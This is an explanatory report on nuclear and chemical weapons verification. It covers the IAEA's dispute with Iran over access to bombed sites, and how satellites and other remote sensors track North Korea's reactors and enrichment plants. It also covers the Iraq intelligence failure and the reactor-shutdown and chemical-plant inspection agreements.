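In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out diversion, but it did not accuse Iran of diverting material. The board and Iran's critics can act on such a finding without proof of diversion, because under Iran's safeguards agreement the inability to verify is itself a matter for the board. In June 2025 the board made separate findings that Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no diversion had occurred. The September 2026 referral was for non-compliance, which can consist of withholding reports and access.

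The formula for alarms from the first section can also show how much a refusal of access should raise suspicion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance beforehand that a state has diverted material, and a 95% chance that a state which has done so would keep inspectors out. If an innocent state in peacetime would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the estimated chance of diversion from 10% to 51%. If an innocent state under bombardment would refuse 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 12%. Two governments can therefore see the same refusal as strong evidence of diversion or as ordinary caution, depending on how often they think an innocent state would refuse.

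The matter would be just as urgent if the probability were low, because Iran has already done most of the work of enriching the uranium to weapons grade. An unrecorded hall using that uranium would therefore need far fewer centrifuges than one starting from natural uranium.

Some evidence does support the claim that Iran's known plants are idle. Iranian officials have said that the country no longer enriches uranium because of the damage to its plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Grossi told the Security Council in late October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). This evidence has little bearing on the Isfahan plant, whose location the agency does not know, or on cylinders that a few trucks could move.

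### Iran's reasons and the IAEA's case

Iran's most substantial objection is that inspections could guide the next attack. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi suggested on 15 November that the agency's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, published by ABNA, a news agency close to the Iranian government, argues that the United States has access to inspectors' information and could use it to choose new targets.

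This objection has some force even if no inspector has ever leaked anything. To restore continuity of knowledge, the IAEA needs to know where the uranium is, how much there is and what protects it. An attacker would want the same information. Iran could reduce that risk by bringing the containers to an agreed place for measurement, but inspectors would still need to see the plants to verify their design.

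Iran also maintains that no rules exist for inspecting bombed sites. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports that Eslami demanded an approved protocol before any such inspections. Iran resents the agency's refusal to condemn the attacks. According to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, Eslami argued that an agency unwilling to condemn them cannot demand access to threatened sites "in the name of ensuring the continuity of knowledge". He presented the suspension as a wartime security measure and denied that secrecy was a motive.

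The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns. The Cairo agreement contained initial procedures for the bombed sites, but Iran cancelled it. On the first day of the attacks in 2025, Grossi also cited resolutions by the agency's member states that call armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law. Iran wanted an explicit condemnation of these attacks.

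Iran's security argument is strongest for the tunnels at Isfahan and weakest for the 13 declared facilities that the attacks of June 2025 did not hit. Inspectors visited several of those facilities in the autumn of 2025. Iran also readmitted inspectors to Bushehr in June 2026, although it had reported attacks there in March and April, so it does not always keep inspectors out of a site that has been attacked. But Bushehr is a power station, and Iran has less to fear from letting outsiders see it than from showing them its uranium enriched to 60%.

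### Rebuilding the baseline

The IAEA wants Iran to submit a special report on the uranium at the bombed sites, with updated design information for the plants, before any inspector goes in. This order helps the verifier, because a state that commits to figures before it knows what inspectors will find takes a risk if it invents them. In August 2025 Iran proposed a different sequence, in which it would submit a report within a month of concluding a new arrangement and then negotiate the terms of cooperation over the damaged sites. It would consider requests to visit undamaged sites case by case. The IAEA held that it already had a right of access and that only the practical details were open to discussion.

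Inspectors would then have to find the containers, check their identities and seals, weigh them and measure the enrichment. If they found all 440.9 kg at the expected enrichment, they would know as much about that stock as they did in June 2025, wherever the uranium had been in the meantime.

A shortfall would be harder to interpret. If inspectors found 430 kg, the missing 10.9 kg would contain about 6.5 kg of uranium-235, roughly a quarter of a significant quantity. The bombing could have caused such a loss, because uranium gas escaping from a broken cylinder or pipe reacts with moisture in the air and leaves deposits in the rubble. Inspectors could sample the debris to test this explanation. If 100 kg were missing, Iran would have to show where the attacks had destroyed more than two significant quantities, though failing to do so would not prove diversion.

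| What needs a baseline | Last good record | Steps to rebuild it | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Iran's report, then measurement of every container | The cause of any shortfall |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | None | Design documents, then a first inspection | What the plant did before that inspection |
| Centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 | Iran's production figures, surviving recordings and a count of machines | How many Iran made unobserved |

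The centrifuges are the hardest to account for. Inspectors could count the ones still standing and look for the remains of others under the rubble at Natanz and Fordow. They could compare their count with Iran's purchases of rotor materials, and with the recordings from 2021 and 2022 if the sealed stores holding them survived two rounds of bombing. But they have no known total to check the count against, and the purchases can't supply one, because a tonne of missing rotor material could have become scrap, spare parts or a few hundred working machines.

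A new agreement could handle this by planning for the upper end of the range. It would set how often inspectors visit, and how hard they search for undeclared plants, as if Iran had made every centrifuge its workshops could have produced unobserved. Iran would have to accept closer inspection even if it had built nothing in secret. It could reasonably blame the bombing for part of the lost uranium record, but the gap in the centrifuge record began with its own decision in February 2021, more than four years before the first attack.

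## Watching from outside with satellites and other distant sensors

Iran still admits inspectors to Bushehr, but North Korea has admitted none to any site since April 2009. Since then, outsiders have learned about its nuclear plants from satellites, its state media and the few foreigners it has chosen to show around.

A *signature* is a physical sign of operation, such as heat, steam or power draw, that an instrument can measure. It is strong if the plant cannot run without producing it, if it can be detected from outside the site, and if few innocent activities produce it too. Reactors have strong signatures because they produce a lot of heat that they must release. The small reactor at Yongbyon gives off about 20 megawatts of heat when running.

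A centrifuge hall gives off very little heat. The first one outsiders saw at Yongbyon had a stated capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, a measure of how much enrichment a plant can do. If each unit took 100 kilowatt-hours, roughly twice what efficient commercial plants need, the machines would draw about 90 kilowatts, less than a two-hundredth of the heat the Yongbyon reactor produces. Yet Hecker (2010) calculated in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that the hall could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea reconfigured it. At weapons grade, that is nearly one and a half significant quantities, about twice as many as the reactor can make in plutonium.

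### Reactors

The most useful sign that a reactor at Yongbyon is running is the cooling water it discharges into the river, which satellites can photograph. The small reactor no longer gives off a plume of steam, because North Korea altered its cooling system to run without the tower demolished in 2008. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) dates the first signs of renewed operation to August 2013.

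Cooling water flowing out of a reactor site shows that a pump is on, but not that the reactor is running. North Korea tested the cooling system of a second, larger reactor at Yongbyon, a *light-water reactor* (one cooled by ordinary water), several times from 2019 onwards without starting the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), a strong and almost continuous outflow began in mid-October 2023. In the cold of mid-December, melting ice and steam finally showed that the water was warm, and the agency concluded that the reactor had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. If the outflow had begun in April, the agency might have waited much longer for that confirmation.

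Frequent images can also reveal interruptions in operation. In the year to August 2024, the IAEA counted eleven stops of a few days each at the small reactor, and one of up to 26 days. Detecting such short stops takes many images. If usable images arrive at random, once every four days on average, the chance of getting at least one during a three-day stop is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. Cloud spoils many optical images, so the agency also buys radar images, which satellites can take through cloud and at night.

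*Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) covers a longer stop at the light-water reactor. The images show water leaving the reactor on 8 August 2025, then not again until 13 November, and consistently from 24 November. On 5 December, snow had melted around the discharge point and a little on the roof of the turbine building. These dates fit the IAEA's account, although the two accounts are not fully independent because both rely on satellite images.

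None of these signs shows how much power a reactor is producing. The IAEA judged that the light-water reactor had operated for about 70% of the year to August 2025, but nobody outside North Korea knows at what power. Burkhard and Bridges could say only that its fuel might contain several kilograms of plutonium. They think the reactor could eventually make as much as 20 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

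An infrared sensor can measure warmth directly. Twenty megawatts of heat will warm river water pumped at one cubic metre a second by about 5°C, which a thermometer at the outlet could detect. Detecting it from orbit is harder because the thermal sensors on the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites resolve areas about 100 metres across, and each satellite passes over a given place every 16 days. The warm patch below a small reactor's outlet may fill only part of a pixel, with the cold riverbank filling the rest.

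A running reactor also emits antineutrinos, particles that pass through walls, hills and the Earth itself. The owner cannot shield them or run the reactor without producing them. Unfortunately, they pass through detectors almost as easily. For a detector containing *M* tonnes of a suitable liquid, at *r* kilometres from a reactor that produces *W* megawatts of heat, the number of interactions per day is roughly

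0.001 × *M* × *W* / *r*².

About 30 antineutrinos a day would interact in a one-tonne detector 25 metres from Yongbyon's small reactor. That is enough to work with, even though a real detector misses many of them and records false signals from other radiation. In the 2000s, American researchers put a detector of about that size next to a much larger reactor at San Onofre in California and could tell within hours whether the reactor was on. But a detector 25 metres from a reactor is well inside the owner's fence, so the owner has to agree to it, as Iran agreed to the IAEA's cameras.

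A 1,000-tonne detector 100 km from the reactor would register less than one antineutrino interaction a year. To get one a day, the verifier would need 500,000 tonnes of liquid, ten times as much as in Japan's Super-Kamiokande, one of the largest particle detectors in the world. Antineutrino detection is therefore a good way to confirm that a declared reactor is idle if the owner cooperates, but it is impractical for monitoring a reactor from another country.

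### Reprocessing plants

Yongbyon's reprocessing plant gets its steam from a coal-burning plant nearby. Burkhard and Bridges explain that the operators use steam early in a reprocessing campaign, to strip out unwanted fission products, and again afterwards, to reduce and solidify the waste. Smoke from the steam plant's stack, which is visible in satellite images, is one sign of reprocessing, and occasional deliveries of chemicals are another.

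Krypton-85 is a more direct sign that a plant is reprocessing nuclear fuel. This radioactive gas builds up inside reactor fuel and escapes when workers cut the fuel open and dissolve it. Ordinary filters do not stop it because it reacts with almost nothing, but a plant can trap it by cooling the exhaust to very low temperatures.

Separating 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium releases roughly 130 terabecquerels of krypton-85, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. If the work takes five months, the release averages about 10 million becquerels a second. If the gas 100 km downwind has spread into a stream of air 12 km wide and 1 km deep, moving at 5 metres a second, it adds about 0.17 becquerels to each cubic metre. The air already contains about 1.5 becquerels per cubic metre, mostly from commercial reprocessing plants, because krypton-85 has a half-life of almost eleven years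 and accumulates. The release therefore raises the level by about a tenth, which a good laboratory can measure. Tracing the gas to one building is much harder, and a sampler that is not downwind will not detect the release.

*The New York Times* reported in July 2003 that sensors on North Korea's borders had picked up raised levels of krypton-85. Computer analysis of the winds seemed to rule out Yongbyon as the source, so officials suspected a second, hidden reprocessing plant. More than twenty years later, nobody has publicly identified one.

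### Centrifuge plants

Centrifuges need a steady temperature, so an enrichment hall often has cooling units outside. Satellite images can show little else besides the building, its power supply and its fences, which are signs that a plant exists but give almost no evidence of whether it is running.

Even cooling units proved an unreliable sign of whether Yongbyon's first enrichment hall was running. The IAEA saw indications from early 2012 that the units were operating. Burkhard and Bridges counted three at first, and six after North Korea doubled the hall's floor space in 2013. North Korea removed one in 2020 and the other five in 2021. In September 2021, analysts at 38 North, a website that follows the country, suggested that the plant might not be operating. The IAEA had also seen indications that the hall was idle for a time, but in 2022 it judged that the hall had continued to run after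 losing its cooling units, "possibly using an alternative cooling system".

An agreement to stop centrifuges would permanently face the same ambiguity. The owner could comply but be unable to prove it with satellite images, or could move the cooling equipment indoors and then run the centrifuges without the images revealing it.

### How far one sign should move belief

The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is the chance of seeing it if the forbidden activity is under way, divided by the chance of seeing it if the activity is not. To update an estimate, an analyst multiplies the odds that the activity is under way by this ratio. This method gives the same results as the earlier formula for alarms but makes several signs easier to combine.

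Suppose an analyst puts the chance of reprocessing this year at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The steam plant also runs for maintenance and waste treatment, so the analyst would expect some steam even without reprocessing. The chances in the table are invented.

| Observation | Chance if reprocessing | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam for at least two weeks | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 32% |
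| Steam for five months | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| No steam all year | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.6% |

Two weeks of steam barely change the estimate, because they are common whether or not the plant is reprocessing. Five months of steam make reprocessing likely without proving it. Seeing no steam is the most informative result, because the plant can hardly work without it. This helps a verifier who wants to know that a plant is idle, but only if the owner has no other source of steam. If there were a 10% chance that a campaign could run on hidden boilers, the chance of seeing no steam during reprocessing would rise from 1% to about 11%, and seeing none would lower the estimate only to about 6%.

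A second sign can multiply the odds again. If chemical deliveries were three times as likely during reprocessing as otherwise, they would raise the 80% estimate to 92%, but only if they add information that the steam did not. Waste treatment may need both steam and chemicals, in which case the analyst would be counting much the same evidence twice.

The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2021) states that the steam plant serving North Korea's reprocessing plant ran for about five months, from mid-February until early July 2021. Design information that North Korea gave the agency in 1992 showed that reprocessing a full core of fuel takes about that long. The reprocessing campaigns that North Korea announced in 2003, 2005 and 2009 also lasted about five months each. A run in April and May 2018 was much shorter, and the agency attributed it to waste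 treatment or maintenance.

The argument is good, but it depended on documents and experience from the years when inspectors had access, so a verifier who had never been inside Yongbyon could not have made it. Even with that background, Grossi told the board in June 2021 that the duration fitted a reprocessing campaign but that it was "not, however, possible to confirm" one, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog sees indications of plutonium work in North Korea*.

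Timing was a bigger weakness. Grossi had reported the steam in March, but its duration was what distinguished reprocessing from maintenance, and nobody could measure that until most of the work was over. In the inequality for timely detection, *A*, the time needed to reach a finding, was almost as long as *P*, the production time. When the agency published its report on 27 August, any new plutonium had been ready for weeks.

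The end of a campaign can also be hard to date. The IAEA saw signs of reprocessing from late January until September 2025, but other analysts reported that the smoke had stopped some time after June. Burkhard and Bridges think 4 to 6 kg of plutonium is a reasonable estimate for that campaign.

### The hall that North Korea had to show

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker and two Stanford colleagues to a building at Yongbyon's fuel plant. Hecker had expected North Korea to have at most a few small *cascades*, or groups of connected centrifuges. From an observation deck he saw more than a thousand centrifuges in two long halls, and his hosts said there were 2,000. He later realised that he had photographed the stored lathes in this same building in 2008.

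North Korea said it had started converting the building in April 2009, the month it expelled the inspectors, and had finished a few days before the visit. Satellite images showed a blue roof about 120 metres long, which did not reveal what the building was for. Analysts spotted the excavation for the light-water reactor within four months of work starting on 31 July 2010, but outsiders had missed the enrichment plant in the same complex for a year and a half.

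The limits of satellite imagery only partly explain why analysts missed North Korea's uranium enrichment. They also gave too little weight to North Korea's own statements. In June 2009 it announced that it would begin enriching uranium, and in September it claimed success in experiments. *Return trip to North Korea* (Hecker, 2010) quotes an official's complaint that "no one believed us" at the time.

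Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running, and he worried that an equal or larger plant might exist elsewhere. There probably was one at Kangson, near Pyongyang, in a complex that the IAEA says was built before the Yongbyon hall. The IAEA first discussed Kangson in its reports in 2018, at least nine years after construction. In 2022 it still said only that the complex shared "infrastructure characteristics" with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. By June 2025, after North Korea had published photographs of an enrichment plant without giving its location, Grossi was calling Kangson an enrichment plant.

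### The plant that satellites caught early

Outsiders did better with the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) dates the first excavations to mid-December 2024. The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns* reports that the IAEA considered the exterior finished in May 2025. In June, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the new building resembled Kangson. Its main hall measured about 120 by 48 metres, against 115 by 52 at Kangson.

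Images taken before the roof went on showed a high central hall between two rows of support rooms. By November 2025 North Korea had added six cooling units, a power supply and a wall with fencing on top. Burkhard and Bridges thought these additions made enrichment more likely. Together they are weaker evidence than independent signs would be, because any well-guarded factory with delicate machinery might have all of them. CSIS noted in April 2026 that no official statement had yet specifically confirmed the building's purpose. That month, according to Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*, Grossi expected a significant increase in enrichment capacity but said the amount was "not easy to calculate" without a visit.

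On 3 June 2026 Kim Jong Un toured a new enrichment plant. State media published photographs but did not say where the plant was, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The IAEA matched the interior in the photographs to satellite images from the construction period. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the agency saw cascades on two floors and calculated that the building could hold up to 28. The match depended on archived routine images taken eighteen months earlier, before the roof blocked the satellites' view of the interior.

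Even with the photographs, the IAEA could not confirm what mattered most for production: how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they worked and how much of the plant was running, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). VERTIC, a verification NGO in London, nevertheless estimated a total for the whole country of 90,900 separative work units and about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or some 13 significant quantities, according to International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). At 100 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the centrifuges behind that estimate would together draw about one megawatt, a twentieth of the heat from the small reactor.

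The early warning is weak evidence that satellites can find hidden plants. North Korea put up the new building in a complex that analysts already watched closely, and gave it nearly the same shape as an earlier plant. In 2009 it had used an old building, and no satellite analyst noticed. An owner who wants to hide a plant would reuse an old building or build somewhere that nobody is watching.

### What remains unseen

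Outside monitoring has also failed to show where North Korea gets the reactor's fuel. When inspectors left in April 2009, the fuel plant could not operate, and Hecker reported in 2010 that the rods in storage would fill one more core. The reactor has started four operating cycles since 2013, so by Hecker's count North Korea must have made about three new cores. The IAEA acknowledged in 2022 that it could not determine where the fuel for the latest cycles had come from. It has seen signs of chemical processing in newer buildings at the fuel plant, and North Korea may make the rods there, but the IAEA cannot confirm this from outside.

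The number of enrichment sites is also uncertain. The IAEA's published findings cover Yongbyon and Kangson, and The Korea Times adds Kusong as a suspected site. In 2025 a South Korean minister claimed that four enrichment facilities were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

The agency's latest findings, from 18 November 2026, again contain good information about reactors and poor information about centrifuges. Grossi said the small reactor was probably still in its seventh cycle, as Arab News (2026) reports. The light-water reactor had been running since late April after a shutdown, according to Semana's *La ONU emite importante advertencia sobre expansión nuclear de Corea del Norte* (2026). Grossi did not say what was inside the newest extension to the first enrichment hall. An answer may take years,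 judging by an earlier annex to the same hall. North Korea finished that annex's exterior in May 2022, and the IAEA could not determine its purpose that September. By August 2024, the IAEA was describing the annex as part of the working plant.

| Development | When it began | When outsiders had public evidence | What the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson enrichment plant | Before April 2009 | 2018, in the IAEA's reports | Satellite images and open sources |
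| First enrichment hall at Yongbyon | April 2009 | November 2010 | A visit that North Korea arranged |
| Building of the light-water reactor | July 2010 | By November 2010 | Satellite images |
| Reprocessing campaign | February 2021 | Steam in March, probable purpose by June | Satellite images |
| Small reactor's sixth cycle | July 2021 | August 2021 | Cooling water |
| Start-up of the light-water reactor | October 2023 | December 2023 | Warm water, melting ice and steam |
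| Second enrichment plant at Yongbyon | December 2024 | Suspected in June 2025, interior known in June 2026 | Satellite images, then state photographs |

### Iraq and the opposite error

Outsiders watching Iraq thought they saw activity that was not happening. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors spent years finding and destroying the country's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. For almost four years afterwards, the only inspections were brief annual checks on declared nuclear material.

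In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and in some areas expanding them. They expected Iraq to have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody intervened. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme.

Satellite images supplied part of the case on chemical weapons. Analysts saw tanker trucks at ammunition depots and associated them with moving chemical munitions. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure and found that the analysts had relied heavily on these trucks, which also had ordinary uses. The United States had also begun photographing the sites more often, which accounted for part of the apparent rise in activity. If a truck is at a depot one day in five, ten pictures a month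 will show it about twice and twenty pictures about four times, even though activity at the depot hasn't changed.

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. UNMOVIC, the UN commission for chemical, biological and missile disarmament, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew the following March. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads, but no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The IAEA inspected the buildings that satellite images showed Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no indication of resumed nuclear activity in those buildings.

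The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to search the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. It found no credible sign that Iraq had made more. It also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to regain the capability once sanctions ended, and that he had stayed ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran. The suspicion therefore had some basis in his intentions, which satellite images could not show.

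Analysts had some reason to start from a high estimate, because before 1991 inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a large undeclared enrichment programme. The analysts' mistake was in how they treated new evidence. If a suspicious truck would appear at 60% of depots with chemical weapons and 30% of depots without them, seeing one doubles the odds that a depot holds weapons, and not seeing one must lower those odds, multiplying them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. An analyst who counts every truck as evidence of weapons and every missing truck as evidence of good concealment can only raise the estimate.

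A visit had already corrected such an error in North Korea. In 1998 American officials suspected that the country was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ni. An American team went there in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. CSIS still cites the episode as a reason not to call any North Korean site nuclear without an independent on-site inspection. The visit took months to negotiate because the Agreed Framework let inspectors watch only a fixed list of facilities, and Kumchang-ni was not on it.

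## Occasional visits by agreement to closed reactors and chemical plants

Governments negotiated each visit to Kumchang-ni separately, but they can also agree in advance how often inspectors may visit a closed plant. They did this in two agreements that took effect in 1997, one covering the reactors in which the United States and Russia had made plutonium for weapons and the other covering factories that had made chemical weapons. Under both agreements, governments kept the number of visits low and generally accepted what the inspectors found.

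### Twenty-seven reactors

US Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement on 23 September 1997. It covered 14 American reactors (nine at Hanford in Washington state and five at Savannah River in South Carolina) and 13 Russian ones. All the American reactors and ten of the Russian ones had already closed. The other three, two at Seversk and one at Zheleznogorsk, were still running because they also supplied heat and electricity to nearby Siberian towns.

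Each country promised not to restart its closed reactors and to let the other's monitors check. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, monitors could visit each closed reactor once a year. They could spend up to five days and 30 person-days there in the first year, and up to four days and 16 person-days a year at each site after that. By comparison, the two IAEA inspectors living at Yongbyon during the freeze spent about 730 person-days a year there.

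The agreement also let monitors install seals or other devices, so that nobody could restart a reactor without breaking a seal or being detected. The White House told the public to expect seals, in fact sheets reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997), but both sides chose to do without them at first. Monitors looked at the control rooms, the fuel discharge rooms, the pumps, the water lines and the pipes that brought in cooling water, and took photographs to compare with what they found the following year. They later added seals at a few key points.

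Photographs are weak evidence that a machine has stayed idle if someone can simply switch it on and off, as with a centrifuge. They are stronger evidence for a reactor that is missing essential parts, such as pipes. An owner could in principle refit the pipes, run the reactor and remove them again before the next visit, but making everything match last year's photographs would be a lot of work for a few months' plutonium. After a monitoring visit to Hanford in 1998, the Department of Energy gave members of the delegation a plaque with a disabled temperature-monitoring panel on it, which is now in the National Museum of American Diplomacy's collection.

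The three running reactors needed a different check. Russia had promised not to use their new plutonium in weapons, so American monitors visited the store once a year and picked a few containers at random. Each container was the size of a coffee can and held about 4 kg of plutonium oxide. According to the fact sheets, monitors would measure whether the contents were weapon-grade and newly made. By 2008 they had confirmed only that the containers held something radioactive. But the containers carried tags and seals, so a proper measurement later would still expose a substitution.

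### Heat for two Siberian towns

Closing the last three reactors took three attempts. Gore and Chernomyrdin had signed an earlier *Agreement Concerning the Shutdown of Plutonium Production Reactors* (1994), which required all the listed reactors to close by 2000 and called for replacement heat and power on the same schedule. Russia never brought it into force because there was no plan for supplying them to the towns.

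The 1997 agreement aimed to keep the reactors supplying heat while ending their production of weapon-grade plutonium. Engineers were to modify the reactor cores by the end of 2000, at an estimated cost of $150 million shared between the two countries. Bellona (2001), an environmental group that follows Russia's nuclear industry, reported that as the deadline approached, it became clear that this would not happen either.

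In March 2003 the two governments agreed to close the reactors outright. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Plutonium Reactor Shutdown*, the United States would pay to refurbish one fossil-fuel plant and build another. Two months later it announced $466 million in contracts. The Seversk reactors shut down in April and June 2008, and the one at Zheleznogorsk in April 2010.

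The delay led to more plutonium being produced. In 1997 the White House expected the monitored stock to reach between 4.5 and 9 tonnes, but it reached 15 tonnes, according to *Russia’s Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (Kovchegin, 2020). The extra plutonium, at least 6 tonnes, equals at least 750 significant quantities, although Russia had promised to keep all of it out of weapons.

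Under the agreement, monitoring of a reactor ends once both sides consider its dismantling irreversible. Russia strips out most of the equipment, demolishes the building, and fills the reactor shaft with concrete and a mixture of clays. It finished the first such job, at Seversk, in 2015 for about $32 million, and Kovchegin gives 2030 as the target for completing the programme. Workers have since finished dismantling the equipment and pipelines at the two Seversk reactors that closed in 2008, Nuclear Engineering International reports. At Hanford, the United States has enclosed six reactors in sealed shells, and its own contractors inspect the insides every ten years, according to the Department of Energy.

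The 1997 reactor agreement is easy to confuse with one from 2000, under which each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. Russia suspended the 2000 agreement in 2016, and its lower house of parliament approved withdrawal in October 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025). That vote did not end the 1997 agreement. The United States was still appointing a co-chair to that agreement's joint commission in December 2012, but the two governments have said little publicly about whether monitoring visits continue.

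### Ninety-seven chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its members promise never to make, hold or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they comply. A new member must declare every plant that it has designed, built or used for making chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, including plants that no longer operate.

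To close a plant under the Convention, the owner keeps people out of the buildings except for agreed work, disconnects the production equipment from its controls and utilities, blocks the pipes with solid plates called blind flanges, and cuts road and rail access for heavy transport. Until the plant is destroyed, the owner may do maintenance only for safety and may not replace or modify any process equipment. Albright and Brannan wanted a similar limit on maintenance at Yongbyon.

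| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Declare the plant | 30 days after the Convention takes effect for the state |
| Close and inactivate it | 90 days |
| First inspection, with an inventory and temporary seals | Between 90 and 120 days |
| Agreed seals and instruments in place | 240 days |
| Start of destruction | 1 year |
| End of conversion, for the original members | April 2003 |
| End of destruction, for the original members | April 2007 |

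After the first inspection, the OPCW may inspect each plant up to four times a calendar year. It gives 48 hours' notice and has to choose the plants so that owners cannot predict the dates. Between visits it relies on the seals and instruments, which are meant to reveal any renewed production or removal of declared equipment.

An owner that wants to keep a plant for civilian work needs the other members' approval. It must destroy the specialised equipment, and the converted plant must be no easier to convert back to making weapons than an ordinary chemical plant. For ten years after the OPCW certifies the conversion, inspectors can visit any part of the plant at any time. The OPCW's executive council then decides what checks should continue.

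By the OPCW's count, 14 countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production plants. Their owners destroyed 74 and converted the other 23, most of which are in Russia. These totals cover only declared plants and would rise if Syria's new government reported more.

### What made a few visits enough

*Reciprocity* helps explain why monitors had such limited access under the reactor agreement. Any limit the Americans wanted to relax in Russia would also have had to be relaxed at Hanford and Savannah River. But the burdens were unequal, since only Russia had running reactors and new plutonium to show, and only the United States was paying for replacements. All members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept the same rules, but most never had a production plant to inspect, and Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. So reciprocity made limited access easier to accept,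 but inspections have also gone ahead without much of it.

A *slow restart* mattered more for the reactors. *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* argues that disabling key equipment, sealing it, and inspecting every one to three years would usually be enough to verify that a plant had stayed shut. It proposes a shorter interval if more than a significant quantity of material remained inside. Tariq Rauf, an IAEA official cited in the report, told disarmament negotiators in 2006 that the checks should depend on how ready a plant was to resume operating.

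The restart of a closed chemical plant is harder to delay, because much of the equipment is ordinary industrial hardware that the owner can buy. The Convention partly makes up for this by allowing four visits a year, where the reactor agreement allowed one. Its test for converted plants is relative. A country with a chemical industry could make weapons somewhere within months whatever happened to its old factories, so the rule can only ensure that those factories give it no head start.

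*Low military value* was the main reason annual visits to the reactors were acceptable. One visit a year would have been far too infrequent by the standard of the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium. The last three Russian reactors together made about 1.5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium a year, or half a tonne each, so one reactor could make 8 kg in about six days.

But 8 kg matters a great deal to a country with no bomb and hardly at all to Russia, which has about 88 tonnes available for weapons by Kovchegin's figures. Suppose Russia secretly restarted one such reactor the day after a visit. If the next visit came a year later, analysis took a month and a response took six months, the reactor would have made about 0.8 tonnes, less than 1% of those 88 tonnes. The estimate of Russia's total production to date is uncertain by 8 tonnes either way, ten times that amount.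 A large stockpile therefore lengthens the production time *P* in the inequality for timely detection, because its owner would need tonnes of new material to make a meaningful difference.

The chemical cases are more mixed. Moscow announced the end of its chemical weapons production in 1987, ten years before the Convention took effect. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s, and the plant that Japan declared had belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Syria's government, though, still had a use for chemical weapons. It declared 27 production plants, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of them. But in 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the Convention.

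Syria's declared plants stayed closed even though its government still wanted chemical weapons, but its list of plants was incomplete. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, several times as many as Syria had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but none did in its first 25 years.

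Both agreements also have a fixed end state, which limits how long inspections must continue. A reactor leaves the monitoring arrangement once its dismantling is irreversible, and a chemical plant must be destroyed or converted by a set date. Several owners of chemical plants missed their deadlines, but each plant they destroyed or converted reduced the inspectors' work. At Yongbyon, dismantlement was always left to a later phase, and inspectors were still monitoring removable parts and intact fuel when North Korea expelled them.

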